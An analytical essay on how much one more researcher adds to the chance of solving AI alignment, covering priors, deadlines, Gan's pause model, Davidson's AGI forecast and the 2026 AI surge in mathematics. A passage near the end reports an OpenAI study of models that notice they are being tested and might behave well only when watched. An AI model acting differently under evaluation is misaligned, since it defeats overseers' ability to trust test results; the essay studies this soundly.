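Replacing the annual budget with E makes a large difference in a growing field. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and has long grown by 25 per cent a year. It has done about 5,000 researcher-years of work so far and, at that growth rate, will have done about 47,000 in ten years and 434,000 in twenty. Under the fusion formula, the field is equally neglected whatever the deadline. Under the deadline formula, a year of a newcomer's work is worth nine times as much with a ten-year deadline as with a twenty-year one.

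If the two deadlines are equally likely, we have to average the marginal chances, not the amounts of effort. The result is almost three times the marginal chance calculated from the average effort, and 90 per cent of it comes from the ten-year case.

An uncertain deadline also brings back some of the value of speed. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the deadline arrives, finishing a year sooner removes a 5 per cent risk of being too late, so it is worth about 5 per cent of V. It is worth less if the deadline would probably have passed before the solution came.

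### Early and late scenarios

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, for estimates to use in his 2015 comparison of early AI scenarios (within twenty years) with late ones (twenty to seventy years). Nobody had to estimate V, the value of preventing a catastrophe, because it is the same in both cases and cancels out.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Range |
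|---|---|---|
| Probability of the early scenario, relative to the late one | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to the early scenario, relative to the late one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the late problem, relative to the early one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

His first model assumes that extra work now does not affect how much others do later. Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so a unit of work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less than a quarter as likely.

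In his second model, he assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work. If a newcomer raises the total done so far by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher than it would have been, however long the field keeps growing. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the early scenario loses its main advantage. Only the first and last medians matter, and early work is about two-thirds as valuable as late work (0.22 × 3 = 0.66).

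Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that work aimed at the late scenario should concentrate on attracting more people. He also suspected that people avoid the early scenario for a bad reason. If AI doesn't come soon, someone who spent twenty years preparing for it will look foolish, even if the bet was a good one.

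The estimates are too scattered to support much more than that. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with their highest. The probabilities also date from 2015, when most respondents thought early AI much less likely than late AI. Someone who now considers the two scenarios equally likely gets 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both favour the early scenario.

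Cotton-Barratt warns that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If alignment needs two hard steps and success is unlikely in either scenario, a marginal unit of work is worth more where others will do more work, and the factor of 10 becomes a factor of one tenth. The first model's 3.3 then drops to 0.03.

### Betting on a single guess

A common argument for joining a field is roughly that the world isn't on track to solve the problem but one big push would be enough, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on that push. Hardly anyone states it this bluntly, but some people worry that others in AI safety overestimate their chance of making the difference because they reason from a best guess of the difficulty.

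Suppose the field will do 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline, a push would raise that to 12,000, and the best guess is that the problem needs 11,000. If that guess were certain to be right, the push would turn failure into success. With a log-uniform prior over a range of difficulties spanning a factor of ten, the push has an 8 per cent chance of doing so. If the range spans a factor of a million, the chance is 1.3 per cent.

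A single guess can also make the push look worse than it is. With a best guess of 50,000 researcher-years, the push still has a 1.3 per cent chance of making the difference under the million-fold range, because the problem may be easier than the best guess. If you used only the best guess, the push would seem pointless, since 12,000 researcher-years wouldn't be nearly enough. Some people use the term *moderate fatalism* for the attitude that fits this, which is to accept that you probably won't make the difference but do the work because the small chance that you will is worth enough.

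### Seven in a million

Under the same assumptions, if the field completes 10,000 researcher-years by the deadline and the prior over the number needed is log-uniform from 10 to 10 million, the field has a 50 per cent chance of success. One more researcher-year adds 1/(10,000 × ln 1,000,000), or about 7 in a million, to that chance.

This is the chance as seen before the field has done any work. If it has already done 5,000 researcher-years without success, the figure rises to 13 in a million. Several other corrections lower it:

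- There may be only an 80 per cent chance that a solution exists.
- Developers may have only a 50 per cent chance of adopting it in time.
- Perhaps only half of the newcomer's work turns out to be relevant.
- The newcomer may have taken a post that an equally good person would have filled half the time.

These figures are invented, but together they cut the 7 in a million to 0.7 in a million. If failing to solve alignment were certain to kill all eight billion people alive, a researcher-year would save 5,800 lives on average. If failure had a 10 per cent chance of killing them, the average would be 580. Neither estimate counts any harm the work does, for instance by bringing the deadline closer.

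To value a career in AI safety more quickly, some people guess the chance that the whole field will avert a disaster, say 10 per cent, and divide it by the number of researchers. That gives the average chance per researcher, not the marginal one. In the example above, the average is 50 in a million per researcher-year, seven times the marginal figure. In Sandberg's ten-idea project, the average is too low, because the tenth researcher adds almost three times as much.

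The chance of success that one more researcher adds equals the average chance per researcher multiplied by the elasticity, so dividing by headcount is right only if the elasticity is 1. One can correct for this by guessing how much worse the field would do at half its size. Some object that nobody can write down a production function for research talent. The curve may have odd bends, an organisation may manage what no individual could, and one brilliant person may be worth a hundred others. These are good reasons to distrust any particular curve, but someone deciding whether to join still needs to estimate its slope at the field's current size, and dividing by headcount already assumes a slope.

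Even a correct figure wouldn't show that alignment is the best career. The figure is large mostly because V is large, and V can be just as large for other work on preventing global catastrophes.

### How small a chance is too small?

A seven-in-a-million chance of success may seem too small to justify a career. In 2013, LessWrong readers debated a much higher estimate in the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called its probability of success "medium", defended this mainly by pointing out that almost nobody else was working on the problem. He added that people shouldn't expect a problem to be hard merely because it is important. A reader called Furcas replied that progress was not the same as success, because getting 80 per cent of the way is no help if everybody dies first.

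Yudkowsky needed the chance to be "medium" because he rejects arguments based on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. In his post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he argues that people who stake their lives on a 1 in 10,000 chance of something enormous will nearly always fail. If one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he thinks there should be another with a better chance.

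Yudkowsky is just as suspicious of people who come up with small probabilities as an excuse not to act. His example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10 per cent. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks nothing in the physics of the time justified a figure that low, and suspects Fermi would have said 1 per cent if he had expected Rabi's reply.

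In the exchange *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky promised to disown a fundraising argument for MIRI if it relied on a chance of 1 in 2,000 or less. The argument multiplied four guesses: 80 per cent that somebody eventually builds advanced AI, 80 per cent that it kills us without safeguards, 40 per cent that people manage the safeguards, and 30 per cent that current work is the reason they do. The product is just under 8 per cent, which Yudkowsky considered a reasonable basis for action. His opponent replied that the last guess should be the chance that we live if MIRI gets the money and die if it doesn't, and that no donor could put that chance at 30 per cent.

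The opponent was right about what a donor needs to know, but a low answer doesn't make the donation a Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky clarified at the end of his post that the whole route to a good outcome must have a serious chance. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each unit of work adds only a small chance. In the example above, the field has a 50 per cent chance and a researcher-year adds 7 in a million, so ten years of work would add about 1 in 14,000. If everybody applied the 1 in 10,000 test to their own decade of work, nobody would join the field and the 50 per cent chance would disappear.

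Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought that even an organisation could be worth supporting without a medium chance of success. He considered 10 per cent a big overestimate of MIRI's chance of making the difference, and supported it anyway. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and that people had spent over $100 million on asteroid risk when the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about 1 in 100 million a year. At that price, a 10 per cent chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars.

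Shulman thought the hard question was how MIRI compared with a donor's other options, including waiting. He asked whether people in 1960 should have preferred ten smart researchers working on safe AI for the next twenty years, or a billion dollars and a large movement starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that a small chance of success justifies the work only if the work does no harm. If the benefit is 7 in a million, an equal chance of causing the disaster would cancel that benefit.

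People do act on chances this small, and *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives voting as an example. By one estimate, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With ten million voters, that is at most one in a million, but voting can still be worthwhile because a better government would benefit the whole population. Elections and asteroid impacts have happened many times, so people have some way to check those estimates, whereas the 7 in a million depends on a prior that nobody can check that way. I would worry about that more than about how small the chance is.

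### When every bit of research lowers the risk

All of these estimates treat alignment as all-or-nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses a model with no threshold. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition to it lowers the risk from every later model by the same percentage.

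The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually everything. In the scenario, if development proceeds at full speed, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control during this period is 75 per cent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent.

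Gan adds up the monthly hazard rates into a cumulative hazard H, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). A 75 per cent risk corresponds to an H of 1.386. Suppose the company stops improving its models for a month at the start but continues its usual safety research. The new knowledge reduces the hazard still to come by about 0.119, while running the existing model for another month adds 0.002, so H falls by about 0.117 overall.

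Each month of research reduces H by less than the month before, because less hazard remains. Over a 12-month pause, the reductions add up to 0.875, which lowers H to 0.511 and the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the risk would match the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 per cent under strict safety requirements. If the company also moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, the risk falls to 15 per cent.

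With the usual amount of safety research, pausing becomes harmful after month 15.9, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the later hazard remains to be reduced. This assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. If by the end stronger models have made it three times as productive and half of the early knowledge has become useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause with extra safety research is month 9.2.

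Without a threshold, partial work has value. By Gan's formula, the first month of the pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 3 percentage points, and the twelfth raises it by about 2.5. A researcher who contributed one thousandth of a month's safety knowledge at the start would raise that chance by about 30 in a million.

That figure is no more reliable than the 7 in a million, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. If the research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and the risk at full speed is still 75 per cent, the 12-month pause leaves a risk of 57 per cent instead of 40.

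The value of a researcher also depends on how the field is doing. A small addition to safety knowledge raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe in proportion to H × e^(−H), which is greatest when the risk is 63 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the same addition is worth about an eighth as much, because there is little left to prevent. At 99.9 per cent, it is worth about a fiftieth as much, because catastrophe would almost certainly happen anyway.

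## How much do the answers depend on the prior?

The estimate of 7 in a million came from a single log-uniform prior. We can test how much the choice of prior matters by trying others and keeping everything else fixed.

Suppose a field has done one unit of work without success and expects to have done four in total by the deadline, and someone offers to add 0.04 units. If a unit is 5,000 researcher-years, the offer is 200 researcher-years, or twenty people working for ten years. For the priors over hard steps, suppose also that the field completes an average of one step per unit of work, so it can expect to complete three more by the deadline.

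| Prior | Chance of success without the extra work | Chance that the extra work makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, shape 1 | 75% | 0.25% |
| Pareto, shape 0.5 | 50% | 0.25% |
| Pareto, shape 0.1 | 13% | 0.09% |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 units | 20% | 0.14% |
| Log-uniform, up to a million units | 10% | 0.07% |
| 1 to 20 steps left, all equally likely | 15% | 0.20% |
| Exactly 5 steps left | 18% | 0.67% |
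| Exactly 20 steps left | 8 in 100 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| 10% on 5 steps, 90% on 20 | 1.8% | 0.07% |

The Pareto and log-uniform priors give very different chances that the field will succeed, but their estimates of what the extra work adds differ only by a factor of about 3.5, ranging from about 4 to 12 in a million per researcher-year. One reason they are so close is that raising the Pareto shape from 0.5 to 1 gives the field a much better chance of success, but also makes it more likely that the field would have succeeded without the extra work. Under a Pareto prior of any shape, the extra work has at most a 0.27 per cent chance of making the difference between failure and success.

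Being certain of twenty steps rather than five divides the added chance by about 350 million. But someone who gives twenty steps a 90 per cent probability and five steps the remaining 10 per cent gets an added chance of 0.07 per cent, almost all of it from the five-step case. The best guess of the number of steps therefore matters much less than the probability given to a short chain. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure of twenty steps, with 1 per cent on five, gets 0.007 per cent, which is only ten times less than the lowest figure from the broad priors.

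The tiny figure for twenty steps also depends on knowing how fast the field completes them. If the rate still averages one step per unit but is uncertain in the way that led to the formula (t/(t + b))^n, the added chance with exactly twenty steps left is 0.02 per cent, about eleven million times higher than that figure. There is then roughly a 1 in 800 chance that the field works fast enough to expect twenty steps in the time it has. Anyone who wants to show that extra work is nearly worthless because many steps remain has to be almost certain of both the number of steps and the rate.

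Confident priors are also more sensitive to the other inputs. If the field expects to do 40 units by the deadline instead of four, the added chance is between 0.0025 and 0.014 per cent under the Pareto and log-uniform priors. If we assume exactly five steps are left, the added chance drops from 0.67 per cent to less than 1 in 20 trillion, because the field would almost certainly finish anyway. If we assume exactly twenty, it rises to 0.0006 per cent.

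### When the expected completion time is infinite

With a Pareto shape of 1 or below, the expected effort is infinite, but the marginal chance is still finite because it depends only on the probability that the difficulty lies between 4 and 4.04 units. With a shape of 1, the chance that the problem needs more than x units is 1/x, so the marginal chance is 1/4 − 1/4.04, or 0.25 per cent.

The mean is infinite because of the probability the prior puts on difficulties far beyond the deadline. Suppose the field would give up after 1,000 units if it hadn't succeeded. It would then use 7.9 units on average with a shape of 1, and 62 with a shape of 0.5. With a limit of a million units, the averages rise to 14.8 and about 2,000. They keep growing as the limit increases, but the chance that the difficulty lies between 4 and 4.04 units doesn't change.

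The infinite mean does matter to a funder who promises to pay until the problem is solved, because no budget could cover the expected cost. It also rules out the shortcut of dividing the extra effort by the expected total, since the result would be zero for every contribution. This shortcut is unreliable even when the mean is finite. With a shape of 2, the expected total is two units, so the shortcut gives 0.04/2, or 2 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.12 per cent.

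### Can a problem be a thousand times harder to make progress on?

If broad priors roughly agree, problems shouldn't differ very much in how far extra effort gets you. Thomas Kwa (2022) argued that they don't in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10 per cent as typical.

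If a problem were ten times more tractable, doubling the resources spent on it would almost certainly solve it, but large and neglected problems are rarely that tractable. If it were ten times less tractable, it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve an expected 10 per cent of it. Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve are easier than that, including starting a colony on Mars and proving or disproving the Riemann hypothesis. So most problems should be within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. If one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another, only an unusually large difference in tractability would cancel that out.

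For the log-uniform box, a 10 per cent chance per doubling means the box spans ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. A 1 per cent chance per doubling means a hundred doublings, or a factor of about 10³⁰. If eight billion people worked on alignment for a century, they would put in less than 10¹² researcher-years. So someone who gives the next doubling only a 1 per cent chance must have some reason beyond uncertainty about the scale to expect no success soon, such as a belief that the problem is probably impossible.

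Kwa allows for such reasons. Some work has linear returns, like paying people to haul rubbish out of a backyard, and other work has diminishing returns that aren't logarithmic. A problem may also have no solution, or nobody may have an approach to it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said Bell Labs had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because it had no approach to them. A commenter pointed out that MIRI saw no promising approach to the core of AI risk, which would put alignment among the exceptions.

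Another commenter called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior" that people should drop once they know how a problem is structured. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have got a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. One critic objected that very neglected problems may be neglected because they are intractable, or may have no organisations able to use the money.

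The commenters also argued over a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without making progress. One put the chance of success in the next 100 hours above 1 per cent, because the student might find a trick. This commenter thought the student would need strong evidence to put the chance below 0.1 per cent, such as learning that the mathematician John Conway had tried the problem and failed. Someone replied that a student who couldn't get hints or learn new material would already have tried every tool they knew, so less than 1 per cent was quite reasonable. The first commenter admitted to going back and forth, but now thought the chance depended on whether the student could learn, and that an academic field working on alignment was less likely to get stuck than one student.

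That seems right, though a field can also get stuck if all its members share the same tools. But even the stuck student's 1 per cent gives a figure far from the one for exactly twenty steps. A Pareto prior with a 1 per cent chance per doubling has a shape of about 0.0145. In the example with four units of effort, the extra work would then have a 0.014 per cent chance of making the difference, about a seventeenth of the figure for shape 1.

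### What a single case can do to a prior

People with different priors usually end up agreeing once they have enough evidence. But alignment has only one history, and astronomers studying the origin of life have shown that a single history may do little to resolve such disagreements.

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which many people have taken as a sign that life starts easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tests this argument by treating the origin of life as an event with a constant but unknown rate. In the paper's optimistic case, life began within 0.2 billion years, and it had to begin within 3 billion for people to have had time to evolve by now.

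If life starts easily, an early start is practically certain. If life is extremely rare, on the few planets where it starts in time, it is about equally likely to start at any moment in those 3 billion years. The chance of a start as early as ours is then 0.2/3, or 1 in 15. The evidence can therefore multiply the odds in favour of easy life by at most about 15. With more conservative dates, the factor is only 1.1.

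Spiegel and Turner then compared three priors, with rates of up to 1,000 per billion years. For each prior, the table gives the probability that the rate is below one per billion years. The 12 per cent figure is theirs, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Equally likely under the prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate | 0.1% | about 0.01% |
| Every power of ten of the rate | 50% | 12% |
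| Every average waiting time | 99.9% | over 99% |

Treating every rate as equally likely gives the opposite answer to treating every average waiting time as equally likely, even though both assumptions sound neutral. The evidence barely changes either answer. Spiegel and Turner think an earlier study concluded that life is probably common mostly because it treated every probability of success in the first billion years as equally likely. Someone modelling alignment could make the same mistake by treating every number of insights per year as equally likely, when it would sound just as reasonable to treat every number of years per insight that way.

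Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, agreed that the prior dominates the final probability, and instead calculated the minimum ratio by which the evidence favours a fast origin of life over a slow one. This minimum was 2.8 using undisputed microfossils and 8.7 using older, contested traces of carbon. After geneticists dated the last common ancestor of all life to 4.2 billion years ago, Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, raised the minimum to 13 but warned that the new date might not hold up.

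People with different priors can agree on a ratio like this, but they still have to multiply it by their own starting odds. Somebody who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a slow origin would still be at 77 to 1. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also conclude that life's early start leaves the pessimistic possibilities open. To illustrate how much one observation can change a probability, they use the example of Alice, who was raised in a jail cell and knows that she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live in any country. If she starts by treating every split of the population between Wales and the United States as equally likely, her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales has the larger population from 50 to 75 per cent.

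The lack of a solution to alignment may be weaker evidence than that. Suppose one person thought the field had an even chance of succeeding by now, and another thought it had none. The failure only doubles the odds in favour of the second person's view.

### Taking a prior from history

Another option is to take the prior from similar cases. Davidson's 2021 report on AGI did this in detail and then varied the choices one at a time. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

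The most important input was the chance of success in the first year of research, which Davidson estimated from four groups of cases:

- Ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build suggested 1 in 300 on a cautious reading and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one. In Davidson's eleven examples of success, the median time was 75 years.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. Since few of these were likely to arrive within a decade, the chance for any one of them should be below 1 in 100.
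- Inventions that had transformed work and society were so rare that the chance should be below 1 in 130.
- Researchers had solved well-known mathematical conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson thought they resembled AGI least. Davidson considered all four arguments weak, settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and accepted anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The next table shows how much this and the other choices mattered. The first-year chance is 1 in 300 except where the table varies it.

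| Choice | Options | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.5% to 8.9% |
| Shape of the power-law tail | 0.5 to 1 | 3.6% to 4.2% |
| Year in which the count of failures starts | 1956 or 2000 | 4.2% or 4.8% |
| What counts as one attempt | A year, 1% more total research, or 1% more computing power for the largest system | 4%, 8% or 15% |

The definition of an attempt affected the estimate a lot, while the shape of the tail hardly mattered. Research and computing power were growing quickly, so many more attempts would fit into the years to 2036. Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8 per cent probability of AGI by 2036.

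In one variation, Davidson supposed that several independent achievements were known to be missing after 64 years of work on each. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of being achieved in its first year of work, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 20 per cent with one missing to 0.8 per cent with three and 0.03 per cent with five. Davidson's other models of this kind did not produce such a steep drop because they allowed for the possibility that only one was missing.

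Epoch AI's guide to the report put the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 6 per cent and the median arrival date after 2100. Those forecasts now look much too cautious. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could succeed half the time at some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. In October 2026, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's article *'It's Soon'*.

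One of Davidson's inputs was also far too low. The central forecast assumed that spending on computing power for the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that four companies plan up to $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026 alone. At that rate they would spend $1 billion in about half a day, though most of the money won't go into training any one system.

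The larger problem is that the method uses no evidence of progress. Davidson left it out to give people a starting point they could adjust, and expected them to adjust downward for the next few years because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. For people who could rule out AGI before 2026, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8 to 4.6 per cent, partly because fewer years would be left. The version that counts calendar years treats 2021 to 2025 only as five more failures, which lower the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369.

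AGI before 2030 wouldn't prove the method wrong, since events with a 6 per cent chance do happen. But anyone still relying on it by 2026 would have been ignoring most of what people had learned about AI since 2021. A prior for alignment based only on past effort and the lack of a solution would have the same weakness, because it would give the same estimate whether researchers had nearly finished or barely started.

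## What evidence bears on how much alignment work remains?

How long other problems took to solve can provide a better prior than a count of past failures. Mathematics has the best records, although the events of 2026 have changed what those records mean.

### How long conjectures stayed open

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures that the research group AI Impacts had found on Wikipedia in 2014. The group recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled, and updated the list in 2020. The analysis included open conjectures because leaving them out would have excluded the hardest ones. To do this, it used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method treats a conjecture that has been open for 80 years as one that takes at least 80 years to settle.

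An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. Under this curve, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, however old it is. Davidson used the same rate in the report on AGI.

As Bergal points out, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody has solved it, so the sample may make conjectures look easier than they are. Very hard conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would have the opposite effect. The far end of the curve, where an exponential would differ most clearly from a power law, depends on few cases.

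At first sight the fit counts against the Pareto distribution, whose hazard rate falls over time. But the data are in calendar time, while the Pareto models are about effort. Suppose the chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is e^(−λt), and the total effort spent on it grows as e^(gt). If the total starts at z₀ and has reached z, then t = ln(z/z₀)/g, so

P(still open) = (z₀/z)^(λ/g)

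The effort needed to settle a conjecture then follows a Pareto distribution with shape λ/g, where λ is the yearly rate at which conjectures are settled and g is the yearly growth rate of effort. A half-life of 117 years makes λ about 0.006. If effort on a typical conjecture grew by 2 per cent a year, the shape is 0.3, and each doubling of effort had a 19 per cent chance of settling the conjecture. If it grew by 4 per cent, the shape is 0.15 and the chance per doubling is 10 per cent. These growth rates are guesses, so the data don't determine the shape, but they are compatible with a power law in effort.

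Whole fields may also have logarithmic returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude. He assumes that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, solving the next batch takes ten times as many resources as the last and brings the same benefit.

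The order in which people tackle the problems makes surprisingly little difference. In one of his examples, a field divides its effort equally among 100 unsolved problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the benefit of an extra unit of effort would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Here it falls by a factor of only 1.4, but with 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9. He expects the logarithmic rule to be least reliable near the beginning and end of a field. His argument here is theoretical, and he left the comparison with historical data to a companion essay.

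A field can follow this rule and still be far from solving an all-or-nothing problem. Suppose alignment requires answers to twenty separate questions, each of which could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with a log-uniform prior. After 1,000 researcher-years on each, the field will have answered about ten. To have an even chance of answering all ten of the others, it would have to put about 73 times as much work into each as it has so far. Counting solved questions can therefore make the field look half finished when nearly all the work remains.

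### The surge of 2026

AI systems then broke the pattern in the conjecture data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples.

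If mathematicians solved 1 in 170 open problems each year, they would solve about 18 of 100 in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's history up to 2025. At that rate, they would solve an average of 0.3 problems in six months. If they kept solving the remaining problems at the 2026 rate, half would be solved in about 11 months, compared with 117 years at the earlier rate.

The surge is less surprising when measured in effort. Under a Pareto distribution with shape 0.3, people could expect to settle 32 of 100 problems by raising total effort to about 3.6 times its earlier level. With shape 0.15, they would need to raise it to about 13 times. AI can add effort on this scale very quickly. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours. One agent would have needed about a hundred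 years of nonstop work to put in the same hours. The computing and electricity cost at least $10 million, according to the Estonian technology commentator Port in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert agent-years into researcher-years, so we can't tell from the data how much total effort rose. But a conjecture's age reflects how many people worked on it and how fast, as well as how hard it was. A half-life in years is therefore a poor starting point for alignment, especially if AI systems start doing much of the work. A prior in units of effort is better, provided somebody can estimate how much effort the AI systems contribute.

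The surge could also have provided data on the shape of P, the chance of success at each level of effort. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking and that the model got most of them from a single prompt. On average, each success took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

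That average is hard to interpret because it covers only successes. As with Hanson's locks, if the agents had a limited budget, even the very hard problems they solved would have taken a short time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company published no data on the problems its agents failed to solve. With the budget for each attempt and a list of failures, we could estimate how the chance of success grows with effort. We know only that about nine in ten problems remained unsolved after this round.

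More effort can still solve some of these problems. The October release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis after about six weeks of intensive work with Claude, the company's AI model.

Estimates of difficulty made before anybody solves the problem would also help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects these for a set of open problems. Mathematicians estimate how many people have seriously tried each problem (from 2–4 up to 50–100) and how long the person best able to solve it would need for a 50 per cent chance of solving it. Comparing these estimates with later solutions would show how well experts judge difficulty. Alignment researchers could make similar estimates, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a solution.

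### Why a proof is a special case

The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) reports that a day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library said they were fully confident in the proof. Mathematicians could accept the proof before they understood it. Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, only 127 came with code of this kind, and the three papers the company withdrew were among those without it.

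A reliable check makes it useful to produce huge numbers of attempts. Suppose AI systems propose 10,000 solutions, of which 1 per cent are sound, and a test passes all the sound ones. If the test also passes 1 per cent of the unsound ones, 199 proposals pass and about half of them are unsound. Ten times as many proposals would produce ten times as many sound ones, but about half of those that passed would still be unsound. If the problem is harder and only 0.1 per cent of the proposals are sound, more than 90 per cent of those that pass are unsound. A proof checker that almost never makes a mistake removes this difficulty.

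Alignment has no such checker. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so researchers test models in more limited settings and don't know how well the results carry over. Models may also notice that they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Tests therefore provide some evidence about behaviour in familiar conditions, but that evidence is far weaker than a proof.

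Physics may be a closer comparison, because physicists need experiments to determine which theory is right. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes AI's results there as mixed, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but the surge was strongest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof is enough to establish a result.

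How much the surge should change a prior estimate of the remaining alignment work depends on what is missing. Someone who thinks the missing steps are mathematical theorems should now expect them to take much less calendar time. The estimate should change much less if they think the main obstacle is finding out whether a method works on systems more capable than any available today. The surge may even make that problem worse, since AI companies can use the same abilities to build those systems sooner.

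### From trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a scale for the difficulty of AI safety that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. The scale helps people state their beliefs as a distribution instead of a single guess. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for instance, Hubinger doesn't rule out Apollo but is somewhat sceptical of P versus NP.

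The scale of alignment difficulty doesn't measure effort consistently. P versus NP ranks near the top because it needs rare ideas, but by one estimate mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, about a thousandth of the work that went into Apollo. The Riemann hypothesis once seemed to belong in the same category, and a mathematician and an AI model proved it in weeks. Although P versus NP remains open, comparing alignment to a famous mathematical problem no longer implies that it will take decades to solve.

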